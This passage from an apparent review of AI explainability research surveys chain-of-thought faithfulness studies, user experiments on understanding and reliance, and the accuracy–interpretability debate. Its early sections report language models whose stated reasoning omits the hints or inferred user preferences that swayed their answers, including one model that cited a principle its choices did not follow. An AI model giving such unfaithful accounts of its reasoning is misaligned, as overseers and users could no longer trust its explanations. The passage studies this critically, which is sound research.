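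Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question to see whether at least one would mention the hint. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance of at least one mention rose to nearly 90% within 16 samples when the hint came from a professor. They take this as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The result is compatible with a model that usually leaves the hint out, and most users read only one response. For hints hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question, extra samples made little difference.

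Results for one kind of hint may not hold for another. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 openly released models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as it would if an agent looked up the user's emails. For every model, the reasoning stated the decision less often when the clue came from the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. The gap was largest for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which came third by Young's main measure. Every model's reasoning also stated the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when it read a summary.

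Gema and colleagues instructed the models to name the source of all information they used. The difference between tools and user messages shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models more often followed clues in the user's message without saying so.

Hints may also sway stronger models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. A model that ignores every hint has no faithfulness rate, because the formula would divide by zero, but its reasoning could still be unfaithful in other ways. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work that found unfaithful reasoning without using hints. A model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give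 reasons each time. At least one of the arguments must be a poor account of what led to the answer.

### Which steps change the answer

Researchers can also test an explanation by altering the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) credits Tamera Lanham and colleagues with introducing two such tests in 2023, one that makes the model answer before it has finished reasoning and one that removes steps. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the missing text. The paper's own method is to insert an error into the reasoning and check whether the error affects what follows.

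As with blanking pixels, these changes can produce something unrealistic, in this case text that the model would never have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by leaving the reasoning unchanged. They let the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and count how often it reaches its original answer from each point. The difference between the two rates measures how much the step mattered.

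In its solution to one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The two steps looked almost equally important in the text. The earlier one had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the later one, which uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did much worse than selection based on the measured effects would have. Training a model for this task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. How important a step looks is therefore a matter of plausibility, and can differ widely from the step's effect.

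A step may be useful even if it has no measurable effect. Each of the 50 continuations contains new reasoning, so a model that can solve a problem in several ways will reach the answer with or without a particular step. The example of the applicant with both income and savings has the same difficulty.

### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They ask a model a question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and have it explain its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer when one or two of the patient's details are changed, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the first model's answer, even when that answer is medically wrong.

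> gain = (prediction accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation removed.

For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to about 37%, so each model's explanations contained some useful information. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the principle, though plausible, did not determine its choices.

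Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The predictors' gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's explanation still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so a good guess at why a model might have given an answer scores nearly as well in this test as the model's own account.

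### Whether more accurate models are more faithful

Siegel and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that accuracy and faithfulness rise together, from tests of 75 models. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation included the new word. In one example, describing a building as "greyish" changed the model's answer about whether an old man was outdoors, but its explanation cited only the man sweeping the ground.

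A simple version of this test counts how often explanations mention the inserted words that changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, so Siegel and colleagues also count mentions of inserted words that made no difference. Suppose 100 inserted words change the answer and 900 do not. If a model's explanations mention 60 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, the rates are 60% and 10%, and a mention is evidence that the word changed the answer. A model that repeats the whole question has a rate of 100% for both groups, so its explanations don't help a reader tell which words changed the answer.

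On all of Siegel and colleagues' measures, more accurate models were more faithful, and so were larger models within the same family. The researchers caution that these results may not extend to cases where a model has a reason to hide what it is doing. Their tasks call for common sense, and on such tasks an accurate model is likely to use the same considerations as a person, so an explanation that sounds right will usually be right.

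Young's figures show a similar tendency. The six most accurate models had an average faithfulness rate of 77.7%, against 59.6% for the other six, and the rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is about 0.76. Size, measured by the number of parameters active at once, explained only 7% of the variation in faithfulness. However, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and found that larger models succeeded more often.

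Other results don't fit the pattern. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in Gemma 3, but they saw no clear trend among proprietary models. They suggest that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reasoning is more faithful in languages with less training text, where models usually perform worse. One possible reason is that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer.

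Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, compared accuracy and faithfulness for individual answers. Two annotators read the reasoning of four models and labelled it as faithful or unfaithful:

| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 77% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 48% |

Reasoning was more likely to be faithful when the answer was correct, but almost a quarter of the correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning. On a set of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but its reasoning was unfaithful slightly more often (26% against 22%). Annotators judged faithfulness from the text alone, looking for signs such as skipped steps and contradictions. Their labels may partly reflect how convincing the reasoning was, which could exaggerate the link between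 correct answers and faithful reasoning.

The evidence suggests that more accurate models tend to be more faithful on ordinary tasks, but the correlation is too weak for an accuracy score to replace a test of faithfulness. In Young's experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B had almost the same accuracy, 85.0% and 84.6%, but faithfulness rates of 84.9% and 68.3%.

### From the model to the phenomenon

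Scientists sometimes hope that explaining an accurate model will reveal how the world works. A researcher might train a model to predict a disease, find out which features it uses, and conclude that those features are involved in causing the disease. Oh and Jin argue that this inference fails even if the model's predictions and the explanation are both perfect. They use "reliable" in roughly the philosophers' sense. Their argument runs as follows:

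1. Reliability compares the model's outputs with outcomes in the world.
2. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model.
3. Neither comparison uses any information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.
4. Two models can therefore be equally reliable, and have equally faithful explanations, when only one of them works as the phenomenon does.
5. So reliability and faithfulness can't justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

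Suppose a sealed machine does the same list-checking task as Sun and Toneva's networks, and does it by sorting. A network that counts duplicates could predict all of the machine's reports. A faithful explanation of that network would describe counting, but a scientist who inferred from it that the machine counts would be wrong. Another scientist, who happened to have a network that sorts, would reach the right conclusion from the same kind of evidence, which Oh and Jin regard as luck rather than knowledge.

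They also discuss less extreme cases. Researchers discovered that the X-ray models relied on markers because the models did much worse on images from new hospitals. But a patient's position during an X-ray might correlate with illness everywhere that researchers can collect data. A model that detected positioning would then make the same predictions as one that detected disease, and would pass every external test. More data would not help unless it included exceptions to this pattern. To tell the models apart, researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could edit an X-ray or look for a ward that positions everyone alike, but either way they would need knowledge about the disease or the hospital that does not come from the model.

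A scientist might try to avoid the problem by building known causes into the model's design. Oh and Jin reply that the explanation would recover only what the scientist assumed. The details that the design leaves open could still work differently from the phenomenon. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, if other theory or evidence gives some reason to take those hypotheses seriously.

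Oh and Jin attribute to Juan Durán the reliabilist reply that, for some kinds of knowledge, a model only has to be reliably correct, and its structure need not resemble the world's. They agree about predictions. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient is ill can rely on a model with a good record, whatever it computes internally. Oh and Jin disagree only about mechanisms, because claims about mechanisms are claims about structure.

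Someone could also object that the argument from luck demands too much. A positive result from a good medical test can justify a belief, even though a few healthy people also test positive. Perhaps a faithful explanation of a reliable model could justify a belief about a mechanism in the same fallible way. But doctors know roughly how often the test is wrong. To defend the inference from model to mechanism on reliabilist grounds, scientists would need to know how often such inferences are correct. They would have to check many of them by experiment, because accuracy and faithfulness scores don't measure this.

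## Measuring whether people understand the system

An explanation can be true of a model without helping its reader understand the model. If a bank sent a rejected applicant every weight in its neural network and every calculation behind the refusal, the explanation would be completely faithful, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether paying off a debt would help. Short explanations can also be misunderstood. A heatmap colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected a model's output, and a doctor who doesn't know this may take the coloured area for the disease.

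A faithfulness test detects neither problem, because it compares the explanation only with the model. To find out whether people understand a system, an evaluator has to give them a task that requires understanding it.

### Four tasks

Researchers mostly use four tasks, which the bank's loan model can illustrate:

- **Forward simulation:** a loan officer reads a new application and predicts the model's decision.
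- **Counterfactual simulation:** the officer sees one application, the model's decision and an explanation, then predicts what the model would decide if the applicant had fewer debts.
- **Error detection:** the officer looks for decisions that the model has got wrong, or for the faulty step in its reasoning.
- **Appropriate reliance:** the officer accepts the model's decision when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

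*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the standard definitions of the two kinds of simulation. In both, as in Mayne and colleagues' test of faithfulness, the prediction has to match the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and gives the explanation that all aquatic animals do. A reader will then expect it to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

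People also need some knowledge of the world to detect a model's errors and rely on it appropriately. Someone can therefore be good at predicting what a model will do but bad at noticing its mistakes.

### Seeing a model's workings

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found this combination in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same apartments and practically the same predictions, but the model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The two-feature formula was simple enough to learn, since it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

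For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

> simulation error = the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at that prediction
>
> deviation = the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate of the price

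People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output most accurately, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because its formula added a lot to the price for each bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

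In the third experiment the disadvantage disappeared. Participants estimated every price before they knew anything about the model, and could revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers also measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards a prediction as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the prediction. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Seeing the simple formula did not significantly change the weight of advice either.

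The fourth experiment suggested a reason for the missed mistakes. Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't. When a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The harm therefore seems to come from how the screen presents the model, and a simple warning may remove it.

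The formula was very useful to the researchers, who saw from it that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the odd apartments accordingly. Seeing a model's workings may help people who are looking for its weak points more than people who are trying to price an apartment.

### Clinicians and biased models

In the apartment experiments, participants had to work out for themselves where the formula would go wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that pointed much more directly at the flaw in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In their study, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing problems. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About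 half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

| | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
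|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps showed that the biased model was relying on the wrong part of the image, yet clinicians who saw them did only slightly better than those who didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Jabbour suggests that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. They would have to know that a coloured bone on the heatmap means the model used the bone in its diagnosis, and then conclude that the diagnosis deserves less weight.

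### Predicting a language model

Language models explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which ought to be easier to understand than a heatmap. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version. For example, the original might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered version whether it could outrun a sports car. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

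The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy was uneven, although Hong and Roth describe it as consistent. Accuracy fell slightly for one of the seven kinds of altered question and did not change for another. With 700 questions, chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference (the standard error is about 2.6 points if the answers are independent). There is much stronger evidence that the explanations made people more confident than that they made people better at predicting GPT-4.

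Some explanations gave readers a rule they could apply to the new question, while others were persuasive but irrelevant. One of the irrelevant ones compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a plausible detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

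Many researchers, including Mayne and colleagues, save time and money by using language models as the readers. When Hong and Roth did this, the explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, so they are only roughly comparable with the human volunteers' results. Still, on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guesses.

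The results also depend on which model reads the explanations. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations they gave after training helped weaker reader models but misled stronger ones. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) investigates whether models can replace human participants. In one task, the models did so well without explanations that adding them could do little to improve their scores. Tests with model readers can show that an explanation contains useful information, but finding out whether people can use it requires human participants.

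### Finding errors in written reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in each format and kept only those it solved correctly every time. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for the errors and were later asked which format they liked best (five had no preference).

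| Format | People who preferred it | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, followed by its execution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller problems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| A direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |

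The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors. It led by only two votes, so the study doesn't establish that people prefer it to plain reasoning. The gap in error-finding is large enough to take more seriously, although each percentage comes from fewer than 50 answers. A few people account for the differences in false alarms. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers planted errors in the general-knowledge solutions for only two of the formats.

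Participants' opinions had some value. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and it did come second. But it also led them to report the most errors that weren't there.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Often users can't check the reasoning at all and have to decide whether to believe the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

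| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

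Palod and colleagues found that showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This result doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

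The researchers recommend giving arguments on both sides, the only condition in which people accepted clearly more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points in the wrong answers accepted could easily be chance. The more secure finding is that no group did very well, since guessing would produce 50% correct judgements and the best groups managed about 60%.

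Explanations helped much more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw only a model's predictions answered 48.5% of questions correctly, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% correctly. The model itself was right 60% of the time. With explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. Without explanations, those figures were 62.5% and 27.5%.

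The contrast probably arises partly because LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to check an argument. Lim and colleagues cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argued in 2024 that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. An argument about a short text can do that, but a heatmap does little to help a doctor confirm pneumonia.

Two other results fit this account. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it provided sources, which they could consult. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes earlier experiments in which explanations either highlighted the features that mattered or showed similar cases. Only the similar cases improved people's overall performance, perhaps because people could compare them with the new case.

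### Complementarity and team accuracy

Researchers often judge a person and a system together, as a team. The team achieves complementarity if the person with the system outperforms both the person alone and the system alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, express this in terms of error:

> complementarity: team's error < the smaller of the person's error and the system's error

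Suppose a doctor is 80% accurate, a model is 85% accurate, and the doctor using the model is 84% accurate. The model has helped the doctor, but the hospital would make fewer errors by using the model alone. If the doctor reached 88% with the model, the team would have achieved complementarity, which means outperforming both the doctor and the model alone. The participants in the apartment experiments did not achieve it on ordinary apartments, where the model improved their estimates but was still more accurate alone than they were with its help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that teams do not usually achieve complementarity, but are more likely to when the person is better at the task than the AI.

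Team accuracy is a poor measure of understanding, because people can raise it simply by deferring to an accurate system. It depends on how people treat the system's right and wrong outputs:

> team accuracy = (system's accuracy × share of right outputs the person accepts) + (system's error rate × share of wrong outputs the person corrects)

The LSAT result, for example, is 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. Suppose one user, Anna, accepts every output. Another, Ben, has a fair idea of when the system fails, so he accepts 95% of its right outputs and corrects 70% of its wrong ones.

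| System's accuracy | Anna's accuracy with the system | Ben's accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 92.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 94.8% |

With the 90% system, Ben's understanding raises team accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. With the 99% system, he does worse than Anna because he overrules more right outputs than wrong ones. An evaluator who looked only at team accuracy would conclude that Anna understood the 99% system better.

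Accuracy is least useful as a measure of understanding when every output in the test is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study that included only correct advice, as its researchers acknowledge. Participants could have gotten every answer right by copying the advice, so better diagnoses don't show whether the explanations improved their understanding or just made them more willing to agree.

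Even when some of the AI's advice is wrong, the evaluator has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced those predictions, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

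Complementarity, where a person and a system together outperform either one alone, is a stricter test than team accuracy, since a person who always defers can only equal the system. But people can achieve it without understanding the system. If a person and a model both estimate apartment prices, and their errors are unrelated and typically the same size, averaging the two estimates cuts the typical error by about 30%, and anyone can do that without knowing how the model works. Ferrario and colleagues add that complementarity is relative, so two poor performers can achieve it and still perform poorly together.

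Understanding can improve a team's results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites 2019 work in which teams did better when people better understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, although the AI itself was no more accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve both clinicians' practical understanding and their accuracy with the system. Better understanding and better accuracy are separate benefits, and each needs its own evidence. Reporting how often people accept right outputs and how often they correct wrong ones, as the LSAT study did, comes much closer to measuring understanding than reporting a single team score.

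### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be badly misleading. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes to 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments after DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, so the explanations people found most helpful came from a model that had played no part in reaching the answers.

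Half of all the answers were wrong, but people who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When people found the reasoning unhelpful, they judged 66.7% correctly, perhaps because an unconvincing explanation made them more careful.

Trust ratings have similar problems. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed, and that people who reported more trust detected fewer errors. Reported trust may also differ from behavior. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in the simple model with a visible formula than in the eight-feature model without one, but their estimates followed both models equally closely.

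### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

Surveys of what the public wants from AI measure how much people value explanations, rather than how well they understand the system. The answers depend heavily on whether the question includes a drawback to providing explanations.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first, participants rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in twenty applications, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce. But when they had to trade explanations against accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

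Two citizens' juries considered the trade-off at greater length. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on 36 members of the public who met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The juries spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing whether AI systems should explain themselves "even if that results in less accurate decisions". They then voted on which of three systems an organization should choose:

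- System A is less accurate than a human expert and gives a full explanation.
- System B is as accurate as an expert and gives a partial explanation.
- System C is more accurate than an expert and gives no explanation.

| Setting | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

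High stakes alone can't account for this pattern, since a wrong decision can be disastrous in either a hospital or a court. The jurors' reasons suggest they were thinking about what a person could do with an explanation. One compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors also said that explanations could help people learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and help others find and correct bias. These benefits are easier to imagine for a rejected job applicant than for a stroke patient.

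The juries were small. Most jurors had answered an advertisement on a job website, although the organizers matched them to the population on characteristics such as age and education. The two groups also differed over recruitment: 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, but the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems. The researchers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match the performance of real systems.

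Jurors also had to assume that the explanations would be useful. A vote for System A shows that a juror wanted a full explanation, but not that they could use one to predict the system's decisions or catch its mistakes. No system on the ballot was both fully explained and the most accurate, so the votes can't show how many jurors would have given up accuracy if that option had been available.

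## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The choices offered to the citizens' juries reflect a common assumption among researchers that making a model more interpretable makes it less accurate. For example, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes.

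Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect, made the best-known case for this view in his 2001 paper "Two Cultures". He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests, which he invented, combine the outputs of many trees and predict better, but nobody can follow that many trees. He called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler accounts are preferable.

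### The argument from noise

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the conflict disappears for a large class of problems. The argument has five steps:

1. Many outcomes are partly random, given the data available. If two borrowers have identical records and only one repays, any model will be wrong about one of them.
2. This noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, so developers restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model.
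3. Among these simpler models, a larger share are about equally good. The Rashomon set of near-best models is therefore large in proportion.
4. Simple models can often approximate complex ones. A large Rashomon set is therefore likely to include a simple model.
5. A developer who finds that model gets both simplicity and accuracy.

Polynomial curves illustrate the fourth step. Any curve with a lot of bends has many slightly different curves close to it, and some of them are smoother. If the margin for "equally good" is wide enough, it will include a curve with fewer bends and a shorter formula.

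The argument has two conditions. There must be enough noise to make many models about equally good, and simple models must be able to come close to the complex ones. Rudin also uses "simple" more broadly than Breiman apparently did, to include generalized additive models. These give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

> score = f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(age)

A linear model can only represent the risk of reoffending as rising or falling with age in a straight line, whereas an additive model can represent it as falling and then levelling off. Breiman's trees were also less accurate than they could have been, because his 1984 algorithm, CART, built them by rules of thumb without searching for the best tree overall. Modern computers can find small, accurate trees within minutes.

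Even when both conditions hold, the simple model can be less accurate than the best one by up to the chosen margin. With a margin of two percentage points, it could make 20 more errors in every 1,000 cases. A wider margin makes it easier to find a simple model but allows a greater loss of accuracy.

### Why images and language are different

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label is not random, and a more complex model can keep improving. Rudin accepts that very large neural networks dominate computer vision and language.

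Noise alone doesn't explain the difference, however. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem, because "She opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or "window", yet complex models are far better at it than simple ones. Equally good models also exist for images. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 performed about equally well, but all were large neural networks. The second condition seems to be the one that fails here, since no known simple model comes close to a complex one on raw pixels or text.

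Crook and colleagues suggest why. Early developers of image and language systems often designed features by hand, but decades of this work failed to produce adequate results. People recognize a chair easily, but they can't express how they do it as a rule about pixels. Neural networks learn such features from data, in forms that are hard to put into words.

Crook and colleagues define the trade-off as the claim that, on some real-world tasks, better performance necessarily means less explainability. This claim could still be true however many simple models succeed on other tasks. But the history of image recognition can't prove that the trade-off is necessary. Breiman mistook a weakness of one algorithm for a weakness of all decision trees, and researchers who infer from past failures that no simple image model exists could be making the same mistake.

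### Comparisons on tabular data

Most evidence against the trade-off comes from tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each feature. An early example came from Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac and responded to Breiman's paper with his own results. His models used between 27 and 36 facts about each borrower, and all performed equally well on the test data. Adding adjustments for particular groups of borrowers did not help. Hoadley's scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built for the same data.

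Breiman thought this case was an exception. Rudin considers it the norm and cites similar results on newer credit data. Hoadley's comparison is limited evidence because it involved a single neural network built before 2002.

Rudin had a similar experience when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features. The researchers could also discuss the simple model with the power company's engineers, whose comments helped them correct problems in the data. Rudin credits interpretability with improving accuracy in this way. A comparison that trains every model on the same finished dataset would miss this benefit.

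Broader comparisons tend to show a small accuracy gap. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but lose accuracy when outcomes depend mainly on combinations of features.

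Suppose a drug works only for patients who have exactly one of two gene variants, and the four possible groups of patients are the same size. An additive model can classify at most three of the groups correctly, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. A decision tree that splits on one variant and then the other classifies every patient correctly, and it is just as easy to follow. So the additive model's failure is not evidence that the problem needs an opaque model.

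The gap was larger in some drug research. Garouani and colleagues summarize a 2011 study in which Johansson and colleagues compared interpretable models with ensembles (combinations of many models) on 16 classification tasks. The best ensembles, random forests, beat the best interpretable method by an average of just under 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

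Garouani and colleagues call this penalty limited, but whether it is small depends on the use. If the accuracy gap is in percentage points, it could mean almost 50 more errors per 1,000 compounds. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking has 1, so a loss of 0.1 is a fifth of the useful range. However, the study predates the tree-optimizing methods that Rudin recommends, which might have narrowed the gap.

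Accuracy also depends on which interpretable method is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, a type of additive model and a method that searches for a mathematical formula performed best. On yes-or-no tasks, no method was consistently best. A developer who tries one interpretable method and finds it less accurate than a neural network has therefore learned little about interpretable models in general. Trying several takes time, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce especially compact models took much longer to train. They call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax", and it applies even if the developer loses no accuracy.

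### A study that measured both properties

These comparisons measured accuracy but assumed that some types of model are easier to understand. In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested both accuracy and ease of understanding in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained models to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

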